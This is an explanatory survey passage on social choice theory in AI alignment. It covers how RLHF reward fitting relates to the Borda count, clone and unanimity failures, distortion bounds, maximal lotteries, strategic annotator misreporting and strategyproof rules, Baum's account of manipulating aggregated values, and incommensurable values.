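*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out the argument that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward has almost no effect on the loss. This happens only when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so a response that actually wins more often must have a higher reward. The average win rate is the Borda score on a different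 scale. The equation between predicted and actual win rates goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

Suppose five annotators rank three responses:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

The Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, yet A beats each rival by three votes to two. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer B to A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. More data would not correct this, because the error comes from using one number per response. B's reward has to reflect both its unanimous win over C and its narrow loss to A, and the win over C raises it above A's.

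B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. The developers have taken a side in that dispute without discussing it. Training can also magnify the result. Without other limits on the model, a lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.31*k*), where *k* is the strength of the training. This factor is 1.4 at *k* = 1 and more than 20 at *k* = 10.

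How developers prepare the data can change the rule. Many collect several judgments on each pair but keep only the majority's verdict, treating the minority's votes as noise. Fitting rewards to those verdicts produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, so A wins.

### Near-duplicate responses

The result of a Borda count can depend on which options are listed, and language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the list contains four near-identical versions of A, and annotators who compare two of them split evenly. Each version now scores 13.5 points, B scores 13 and C scores 8, so A has overtaken B even though no one's preferences have changed.

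Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a response very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same reward and all the earlier rewards barely change. They prove that standard reward fitting fails this test. In their example, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art.

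Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each response by how distinctive it is. They represent responses as points in a space, and each response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. If the space is a square with responses at three corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added beside one of the responses with weight 0.375, the two mostly share that weight, at 0.025 and 0.395, and the others have 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-copies if people value nearby responses almost equally, and in the Paris example the average rewards hardly changed.

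Developers still have to decide what "nearby" means. If distance is based on wording, two medical answers that differ only in a dose of 5 or 50 milligrams may be close together, and the method would treat them as near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues say their example does not show how common the problem is. Their proofs also assume many comparisons of every pair, but a new response may appear in only one comparison.

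### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one response to another, both the Borda count and an idealised reward model rank the preferred response higher. Real reward models do not have this guarantee because they compute all rewards from shared parameters, so they cannot score each response separately. Sharing parameters lets them score responses that no annotator has seen.

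Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. They proved that, for a wide class of losses including Bradley–Terry, some set of annotators unanimously prefers a response that the fitted model ranks lower. Their counterexample has two features, here called detail and politeness:

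| Response | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators value the two features equally, so they rank X first and Z last. The other 40% dislike detail and ignore politeness, so they rank Z first and X last. Every comparison then splits 60 to 40. An exact fit would need the same reward gap for every pair, which is impossible because the gap between X and Z is the sum of the other two gaps. The closest possible fit gives politeness no weight.

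If we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of Z has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more politeness, everybody prefers that copy to Z because the 60% gain more politeness than they lose in detail and the 40% prefer less detail. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on detail, so the copy gets a lower reward. Getting this comparison wrong adds very little to the loss, since the two responses barely differ.

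A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture the same for the much larger networks that developers use. Their explanation is that disagreement between annotators keeps the rewards small, so the model has limited capacity to separate responses and uses it on comparisons that are frequent or that involve very different responses.

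Large groups of annotators will rarely be unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to constitutional AI, treating each written principle as a voter. Unanimity is more likely with few principles, and a reversal would give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. But in the counterexamples the two reversed responses are nearly identical, so a user would be little worse off with the wrong one. The proofs show that reversals are possible, but not that large ones happen.

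Hollender and Kraiczy also look for training data that restores the guarantee. Each comparison has a direction, meaning the mix of features in which the two responses differ, and a length, meaning how much they differ. If the data cover all directions evenly and all lengths are equal, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ. Even coverage is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. What counts as even coverage depends on the chosen features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether any choice is right.

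Majority preferences can still lose under these ideal conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, because a rule that always followed the majority would switch entirely from one group's view to another's when the second group's share passed 50%. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a different algorithm for linear rewards. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm produced fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley–Terry. How to run it efficiently with many responses is an open question.

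### Equal win rates, different welfare

Pooled comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 point of utility, and 40% prefer B by 10 points. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, yet choosing A over B lowers average utility by 3.4 points. If instead the 60% prefer A by 10 points and the 40% prefer B by 1, A still wins 60% of comparisons, but choosing it raises average utility by 5.6 points. A developer who sees only the win rate cannot tell these two populations apart.

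Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with mild preferences sometimes pick the response they like less, but the resulting win rates still don't determine the average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 6. The formula predicts that A wins 53% of comparisons, although A is worse by 1.2 points on average. It predicts the same 53% if everyone prefers A by 0.12 points. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, every method misses the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount for some pair of annotators.

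Asking each person more than one question can separate such populations. If developers put the same comparison to everyone twice, and people answer afresh each time, 87% of people in the divided population would repeat their answer, compared with 50% in the population where everyone is nearly indifferent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports several theorems of this kind. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, developers can work out the distribution of annotator types from either two comparisons per annotator or questions that ask for the best of three responses. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

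Even with complete information, developers would have to choose what to maximise. Suppose one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities ranks the responses equally, but multiplying them ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 exceeds 3 × 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* introduces a method that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In experiments, the method detected influences on annotators that the data did not record. It can help developers notice a disagreement, but they must still decide how to settle it.

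*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* starts from the point where developers already know each person's preferences. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, with personal weights θ. For any model, it defines an impact vector

ψ = average of α(*p* − ½),

where α is the difference in features between two options, *p* is the probability that the model picks the first option, and the average runs over all the decisions the model will face. A person's gain, compared with deciding by coin toss, is then θ·ψ.

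Suppose kidney software always chooses patients who would gain three more years of life but have waited one year less. Its impact is (1.5, −0.5). Ines, who gives years of life a weight of 1 and waiting a weight of 0.5, gains 1.25. Ruth, whose weights are 0.2 and 1, loses 0.2.

The paper's main theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and that each impact inside it corresponds to a single setting of the model's relevant parameters. Designers can therefore look for the impact with the highest total gain among those that leave Ruth no worse off than a coin toss would, then find a model that produces it. This makes trade-offs much easier to see and control. Designers must still supply individual preferences on a common scale, the weight each person gets, and a forecast of the decisions the model will face.

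### Choosing a response at random

A reward model ranks all responses in a single order, so it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle. In the probabilistic model of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Even when some responses form a cycle, another response may still beat all the others.

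The remedy is to choose among responses at random, with probabilities set by a maximal lottery. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no single alternative or other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn, who developed it in 1984. When three equal groups form a cycle over the kidney policies, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of one third. Each policy beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so an equal mix ties on average with any policy or mix of policies. Any unequal mix loses on average to one of the three policies.

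When one response beats every other response, a maximal lottery always picks it. With the five annotators above, the maximal lottery picks A, while the Borda count picks B.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) extends this idea to language models. It leaves out the reward model and trains a language model against rivals, usually versions of itself, until no rival produces responses that people prefer more than half the time. In an experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a simulated population had cyclic preferences over three colours, and the trained model gave each colour about 33% of the time.

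Randomising avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers. That seems harmless for colours, but much less so for medical advice or the order of a transplant list. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a warning that the public would have to be consulted, and perhaps educated, before such a system was used. If the favourite of a 51% majority beats every rival, maximal lotteries also choose it with certainty, however strongly the other 49% object. They are immune to exact duplicates, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that near-duplicates can shift the probabilities.

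### The worst-case loss of welfare

Comparisons cannot identify the response with the highest average utility, but they may still lead to a fairly good one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the shortfall by *distortion*, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case the method achieves half the average utility that was possible.

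They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that each person picks *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Their bounds use the quantity

*D* = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D*, even with unlimited data. Maximal lotteries achieve *D*. The Borda count, which RLHF follows without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a distortion of at most *D*². For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the best possible. At β = 5, *D* is 2.53, so a maximal lottery always achieves at least 39% of the best average utility, while the *D*² bound guarantees only 16% for the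 Borda count.

The following example shows why no method can avoid some loss. Suppose β = 5 and about 11% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.05. The minority's preference is 20 times as strong, but it moves their choice probabilities only about eight times as far from 50%, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. As a result, every response wins half its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.11, compared with 0.044 for the others, but the comparison data cannot distinguish it from them.

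RLHF does worse when developers restore the penalty. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses in which annotators nearly always see comparisons with C, while the starting model almost never produces C. The penalty prevents training from making C common, so training can only choose between A and B. The reward model scores those two mainly by how they fare against C. It gives B the higher reward because a tiny minority loves B, although A has a far higher average utility. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited if developers choose the pairs in a correlated way. NLHF's distortion stays at or below *D* throughout. Gölz and colleagues do not know how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses drawn from the starting model, which is perhaps the more natural design.

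All these figures depend on comparing utilities between people. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β. A person who answers consistently therefore counts as one who cares strongly, as in the model for driverless cars.

### Whether deployed systems suffer these failures

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that such guarantees typically concern worst cases and ignore how real data are distributed. Distortion could be 6 for some hypothetical population but close to 1 for actual users. Most of the proofs also consider a single prompt, while real reward models generalise across many, and the errors this causes could be larger or smaller than those the theorems describe.

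Some of the idealisations do not exaggerate the problem. A theorem showing that unlimited comparisons cannot reveal average utility also applies to developers with limited data of the same kind. The results on equal win rates are therefore the most secure of the four, since they depend on what developers ask and not on which algorithm they use. Judging the practical importance of the results on near-duplicates and unanimity requires more evidence about how often the troublesome responses occur.

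Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to one public system, Chatbot Arena. Its users submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and pick the one they prefer. The site then ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, so the top-ranked model could serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and this kind of uneven sampling can in theory make the distortion unlimited. But users record only which response they preferred, so the votes alone cannot show whether this has happened.

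## Strategic misreporting and other ways to manipulate the aggregate

Fitting a reward model to annotators' choices comes close to running a Borda count, under which a voter can gain by lying, as Ines would in the kidney vote. In the earlier example of five annotators, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If everyone is honest, B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If the three report A, C, B instead, B drops to 4 points, C rises to 5, and A, their true favourite, wins with 6.

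Annotators in RLHF don't submit rankings, so the three would lie by picking C whenever they see B and C side by side. The other two can retaliate by reporting C, B, A. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6, even though all five people prefer B to C. The three could make A win again by returning to their honest ranking, but then the two would do better to report honestly too, and B would win again. Each group's best report keeps changing in response to the other's.

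### Theorems about strategyproof rules

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Suppose a rule accepts every profile of rankings, always selects a single winner without using chance, and lets each of at least three alternatives win on some profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, implies that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

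With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a voter can misreport only by voting for the alternative they like less, which can't help them. With a third alternative, voters can gain by misreporting, as the three annotators did when they used C to pull B down. To prevent this, a rule's comparison of A with B must not depend on where voters place C. This requirement is close to Arrow's independence condition, and it leads to a dictator in much the same way.

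The theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by lying under some profile of preferences. It does not establish how often such profiles arise or whether that person would know enough to exploit one.

Gibbard published a separate result in 1977 on rules that use chance. For these rules, "strategyproof" means that no one can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities are consistent with their true ranking. With three or more alternatives, a strategyproof rule that always chooses a unanimous favourite must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite. The dictator in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is always the same person, whereas a random dictatorship can give everyone an equal chance of being drawn.

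Designers who don't insist that a unanimous favourite must win could, for example, pick two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but the random pick may leave out the alternative that everyone likes best.

### Averaged weights for driverless cars

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, looked at what strategic behaviour does to the averaging of people's weights that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for driverless cars. Their model has two groups, a majority A and a minority D that makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within a group wants the same weights. Each group reports its list of weights as an arrow θ of length 1, so that only the direction matters. The system then acts on

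θ_C = (αθ_D + (1 − α)θ_A) / ‖αθ_D + (1 − α)θ_A‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of an arrow.

Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose arrows are at an angle φ then disagree on a fraction φ/180° of all choices, or half at 90° and five-sixths at 150°. When both groups are honest, the fraction of disputed choices that go the minority's way is the angle between θ_C and θ_A divided by the angle between θ_D and θ_A.

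If the majority's arrow is (1, 0) and a 30% minority's arrow is at 90° to it, at (0, 1), the average is (0.7, 0.3). That average lies 23.2° from the majority's arrow, so the minority prevails in about 26% of disputes. At 150°, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8° from the majority's arrow, so the minority prevails in about 12.5% of disputes. Where the two arrows point in opposite directions they cancel, and most of what remains comes from the majority. The minority prevails in close to 30% of disputes only when the groups barely disagree and it least needs protection.

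If the groups report strategically, the minority loses even this. Suppose that in kidney allocation the majority cares only about years of life gained, (1, 0), and the minority only about years waited, (0, 1). The majority can report (0.90, −0.43), pretending that a long wait should count against a patient. The average becomes

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0),

which points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority was honest here, but no other report would have served it better.

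That pair of reports is a *pure Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each group makes one definite report and neither can gain by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, because for whatever the minority reports, the majority has a report that cancels it. They also prove that an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than

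180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

For a 30% minority the limit is about 155°, so an equilibrium exists at both 90° and 150°, and the shares of 26% and 12.5% both fall to zero. For a 45% minority the limit is about 125°, so when the groups are 150° apart, at least one always wants to revise its report, as with the five annotators.

The minority would also lose every dispute under a simple majority vote on each case. So strategic reporting doesn't make averaging worse than majority rule, but it removes the compromise that was the reason to average.

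The result seems more relevant to a small panel of stakeholders, or to an organised campaign, than to casual visitors to the Moral Machine. The model lets groups report weights directly and requires them to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average points. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not coordinate, but a visitor to the Moral Machine did not know what others had answered and could hardly move a mean over so many people.

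### Strategic annotators in RLHF

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who answer comparisons to steer the final model toward the behavior they want. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, but the annotator may answer as though their weights were different.

One of their examples has two annotators and two responses. The first annotator gives detail a weight of 1 and ignores politeness, and the second does the opposite. Response P has half a unit of each feature, while Q has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no politeness. If both annotators are honest, P has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. The first annotator then answers as if politeness had a weight of −1. P's apparent total falls to 0.5, so Q wins, and the first annotator's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. As in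 the kidney case, the liar gains by pretending to dislike what the other side values.

A single annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. One response has 0.99 units of accuracy. The other has 0.01 units of humour and one unit of bullet points, which no annotator values. If the eleventh annotator falsely reports a weight of 10 for bullet points, the second response appears to be worth 10 and beats the first, which is worth 9.9, even though the second response's true total value is 0.01.

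These numbers are illustrative, but Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same construction to prove that one liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof covers one existing method, which estimates each annotator's reward separately and then maximises the sum, with an allowance for estimation error. It also requires that the liar can claim preferences as strong as everyone else's combined. An annotator can do that by always choosing the same way, because under the Bradley–Terry formula more consistent choices imply stronger preferences. Standard RLHF pools all the choices, so an annotator who supplies one-eleventh of them should have less influence.

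Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one that nobody can manipulate) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare, where *k* is the number of annotators. This limit holds even with unlimited data.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by giving each response its own feature, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order. A deterministic method must then be a dictatorship, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For randomized methods, the proof uses Gibbard's related 1978 theorem, which leaves only mixtures of dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed alternatives.

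To see where the fraction comes from, suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing it would produce a total value of 9.9. A dictator, random or not, picks a favourite and produces about 1. Rules confined to two alternatives hardly help, because when there are many responses, those two will rarely include the shared second choice. A method that reliably finds good second choices has to use what people say about them, and on some profile of preferences that gives somebody a reason to understate how much they value their second choice.

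The bound rules out any general method that is both fully strategyproof and close to the best total. It doesn't imply a 90% loss on ordinary data, because ten annotators with ten different favourites and one shared near-favourite are an extreme case.

### Medians

When preferences are restricted in certain ways, some aggregation rules give no one a reason to misreport. Suppose three people must agree on how many points a kidney patient gets per year of waiting, and they want 2, 5 and 9. If the authority takes the mean, the person who wants 9 can report 20 and get exactly 9. If it takes the median, the result is 5, and she can't raise it by exaggerating, only lower it by reporting less than 5. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that no one can gain by misreporting under the median rule when preferences are single-peaked.

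There is more than one way to extend the median to an algorithm with many weights. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the geometric median is not strategyproof in general, while the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups acting together. In their own two-group model, the coordinate-wise median is the majority's list of weights, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. This is worse for the minority than averaging honest reports.

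To limit misreporting in RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a coordinate-wise median with a safety margin. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and finds which weights are compatible with the data. It then chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians those weights allow. They prove that an annotator's possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median weight.

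The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that each annotator's comparisons cover the whole range of behaviour the model might adopt, and that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Under these assumptions, only the sign of each median weight matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more politeness can't gain by claiming to want less. But the proof doesn't apply when features are linked, as they often are in practice. For example, a model can't freely increase both detail and brevity.

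Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the method falls short of the best average welfare. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the best behaviour, the bound is

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

Adding annotators shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term unchanged.

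I would not rely on this bound where a minority feels strongly.

The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as annotators are added, which is true when opinions are spread symmetrically. If 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it 5, the mean is 0.8 but the median is −1, however many people take part. The method would then minimise a feature that raises average welfare.

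### Random dictators and votes on single cases

Random dictatorship treats minorities better. In the two-group model, a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, whatever the angle. Nobody has a reason to lie either, because anyone's report might be the one that decides the outcome.

Critics of random dictatorship object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions, and suggest that the ethics of driverless cars may be one. A random dictator also never picks a compromise that everyone ranks second, as in the case of the ten annotators.

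The draw can be repeated for each decision so that no one person is in charge of everything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, if utilities are weighted sums of features, this gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all decisions. A single model that answers partly at random can match that welfare exactly, or as closely as its designers like.

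The paper also proves that the welfare loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. These results are encouraging, but the calculation used preferences fitted to recorded choices and did not test whether anyone would try to manipulate the system.

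Designers who dislike lotteries could hold a vote on each case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this is strategyproof when every case has two options and each person's welfare is the average over all the cases. A false vote on one case can only make that case worse for the voter and doesn't affect the others. Majority voting on each case is strategyproof in this setting, but it ignores how strongly people feel and lets the same majority win every time.

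The same paper finds that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if honest annotators always pick the option they prefer and the model faces the same mix of paired options in use as in training. Under these conditions, an annotator who prefers B to C but picks C makes the model choose C over B more often, which is a worse result for them. In the Borda example, the model picks the best of A, B and C, so the same lie gets the annotator A rather than C. Developers who train a model towards its highest-reward response are closer to the Borda case.

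### Payments

Economists can also discourage lying by charging people for the effect of their reports. Under a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes everyone else. In the example with detail and politeness, an honest first annotator pays nothing. If she lies and Q replaces P, the second annotator loses 0.5, so she pays 0.5 for a gain of 0.25 and ends up worse off than if she had been honest.

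Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several attempts to adapt such payments to RLHF, but they think using money is often impractical. Payments also need a common scale for comparing how much different people value something, and money is a poor one because, as Baum points out about markets, wealthy people may pay a lot for something they don't care much about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe a scheme that adjusts the weight of each annotator's feedback over time to favour the most accurate annotators. That may work for factual questions, but in a dispute about values, a designer who measured accuracy by agreement with other annotators would penalise honest dissent.

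### Changing the voters, the questions or the values

All these remedies take the voters and their true preferences as given. Baum defines manipulation much more broadly, as any action that changes society's aggregate values in a way that suits the person taking it. His categories follow the designers' decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. He also distinguishes manipulating a system's design from manipulating its operation.

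People can manipulate the aggregate by changing whose values it includes. In RLHF, designers influence the result by choosing whom to hire as annotators. Outsiders can change the electorate too, for example by telling opponents the wrong day to vote, intimidating them, or killing them. Baum argues that a system that aggregates the values of everyone alive today would under-represent Indigenous peoples because of past genocide. He also imagines a country that builds a powerful AI system to follow the values of all living people, and a rival that responds by killing that country's population. If the values of AI systems also counted, somebody could win by making copies of those systems.

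A designer can manipulate the aggregate by asking loaded questions or leaving options off the list. An outsider can tamper with the recorded answers, or feed the system misleading inputs so that it infers the wrong values. Respondents can misreport their values strategically, which also changes the measured values without changing the real ones.

People can also shift the aggregate by changing what others value, through means that range from teaching and open argument to propaganda and forced assimilation. A system that learns from people's current values will reflect the change however it came about.

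**Changing how answers are combined.** Hackers can alter the count, and designers can list the rules that have a respectable ethical defence, work out which one gives the result they want, and adopt it with that defence. The designers' method is harder to detect than redrawing voting districts.

A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent most of these other kinds of manipulation, and some rules make them easier. Under random dictatorship, where each member has an equal chance of being picked to decide, a group with 30 of 100 members has a 30% chance of deciding. If it brings in 30 allies, it has 60 of 130 members and a 46% chance. Under majority rule, the group would still be in the minority after adding those allies.

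Baum supports his categories mainly with examples from politics, including voter suppression, sham elections and gerrymandering. These examples show that people manipulate collective decisions when the stakes are high, but not how often anyone has manipulated an algorithm this way. He expects the danger to grow as the systems become more powerful, and sees little need for countermeasures in research prototypes that affect almost nobody.

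### Telling good influence from bad

Under this broad definition, some influence is acceptable. Ethics teaching and good arguments change what people value, and campaigns for women's suffrage changed whose views counted. Designers who want to block bad influence need a way to tell it from the acceptable kind, and Baum argues that they can't get one from society's aggregate values.

In the kidney example, Ines and Tom prefer life-years to longest wait, Ruth prefers the reverse, and life-years wins by two votes to one. Then a campaign changes Tom's mind, and longest wait wins. The campaign may have taught him something true about how older patients fare while they wait, or it may have frightened him with an invented story. An aggregation rule must return the same result in both cases, because its only input is the profile of rankings and Tom's new ranking is the same in both.

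Asking the three to vote on whether the campaign was acceptable doesn't help much. If people tend to approve of campaigns that favour their side, a majority would have condemned this one beforehand and would endorse it afterwards. In the extreme case, a faction kills its opponents and the survivors approve. Someone has to decide whether to trust the earlier or the later vote, on grounds other than the votes themselves.

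Baum offers three possible tests for whether a manipulation is bad. An existing collective process may forbid it, as when a democracy has outlawed killing. It may give the system a worse specification of who counts, how to measure their values or how to combine them. Or it may be bad according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on what people value.

Existing law draws on a society's collective choices, so the aggregate can supply a standard in many practical cases. But that law came from an earlier process with its own electorate and opportunities for manipulation, and in a dictatorship there may have been no such process. Calling one specification better than another presupposes a standard. If only living adults have standing, killing some of them doesn't make the specification worse, because the dead no longer count. To condemn the killing in a country without democratic laws, a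 designer has to appeal to an ethical theory that holds regardless of what the survivors think.

Baum considers a hybrid system as one response. It would mainly maximise the total quality of people's experiences, and follow society's aggregate values only where doing so doesn't significantly reduce that total. This limits what a manipulator can achieve by changing the votes, but it imposes an ethical theory on people who may reject it, which the designers hoped to avoid by consulting society.

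## Values that people cannot rank against each other

Voting rules, and most ways of manipulating them, assume that people have rankings to report, but some people may not. No matter how long they think about it, a person may be unable to say whether a kidney should go to the patient who would gain more years of life or to the one with small children. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has no ranking or just can't find it. A few experiments have looked at what people do when they are free not to choose.

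### Incommensurable and incomparable

*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable options. Two values are *incommensurable* if no single unit measures both. Two options are *incomparable* if they stand in no ranking at all, not even a tie, in the respect that matters for the choice. Lengths can be incommensurable and still be ranked. The Pythagoreans discovered that no length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer.

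Someone might always favour the younger patient and consider drinking habits only when two patients are the same age. No difference in drinking makes up for a year of age for her, so she has no exchange rate between the two, but she can still rank every pair of patients. Arrow's theorem and the usual voting rules use only her ranking. A method that fits weights also requires an exchange rate, because weights of 0.1 and 0.5 imply that one unit of the second feature makes up for five units of the first. Incomparability, where a person cannot rank two options at all, is a problem for both kinds of method.

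Chang stresses that comparisons are always made in some respect. Two patients may be incomparable in the overall strength of their claims but easy to rank by age. She also doubts that values have a fixed order of importance in the abstract. A doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20, and so has time to eat well, has not misjudged the value of life, even though human life seems more important than a good meal. If Chang is right, the public may have no meaningful way to answer whether life-years matter more than fairness unless they are given a specific case.

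### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options have no ordinary ranking uses three options. Suppose Nadia, a survey respondent, compares two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no children. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two young children.

1. Nadia judges that neither patient has the stronger claim.
2. Patient A+ is just like A but would gain 21 years. A+ has a stronger claim than A.
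3. Nadia still does not think that A+ has a stronger claim than B.
4. If A and B had exactly equal claims, anyone with a stronger claim than A would also have a stronger claim than B. A+ would then beat B, which contradicts step 3.

So A's claim is neither stronger than B's, nor weaker, nor equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better still doesn't settle the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of the argument about preferences go back to the 1950s.

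Philosophers have at least four explanations of what is going on.

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Either one patient has the stronger claim or the two claims are exactly equal, but Nadia can't tell which. Step 1 is then about her uncertainty rather than about the patients. With more information or thought, she might be able to complete her ranking.

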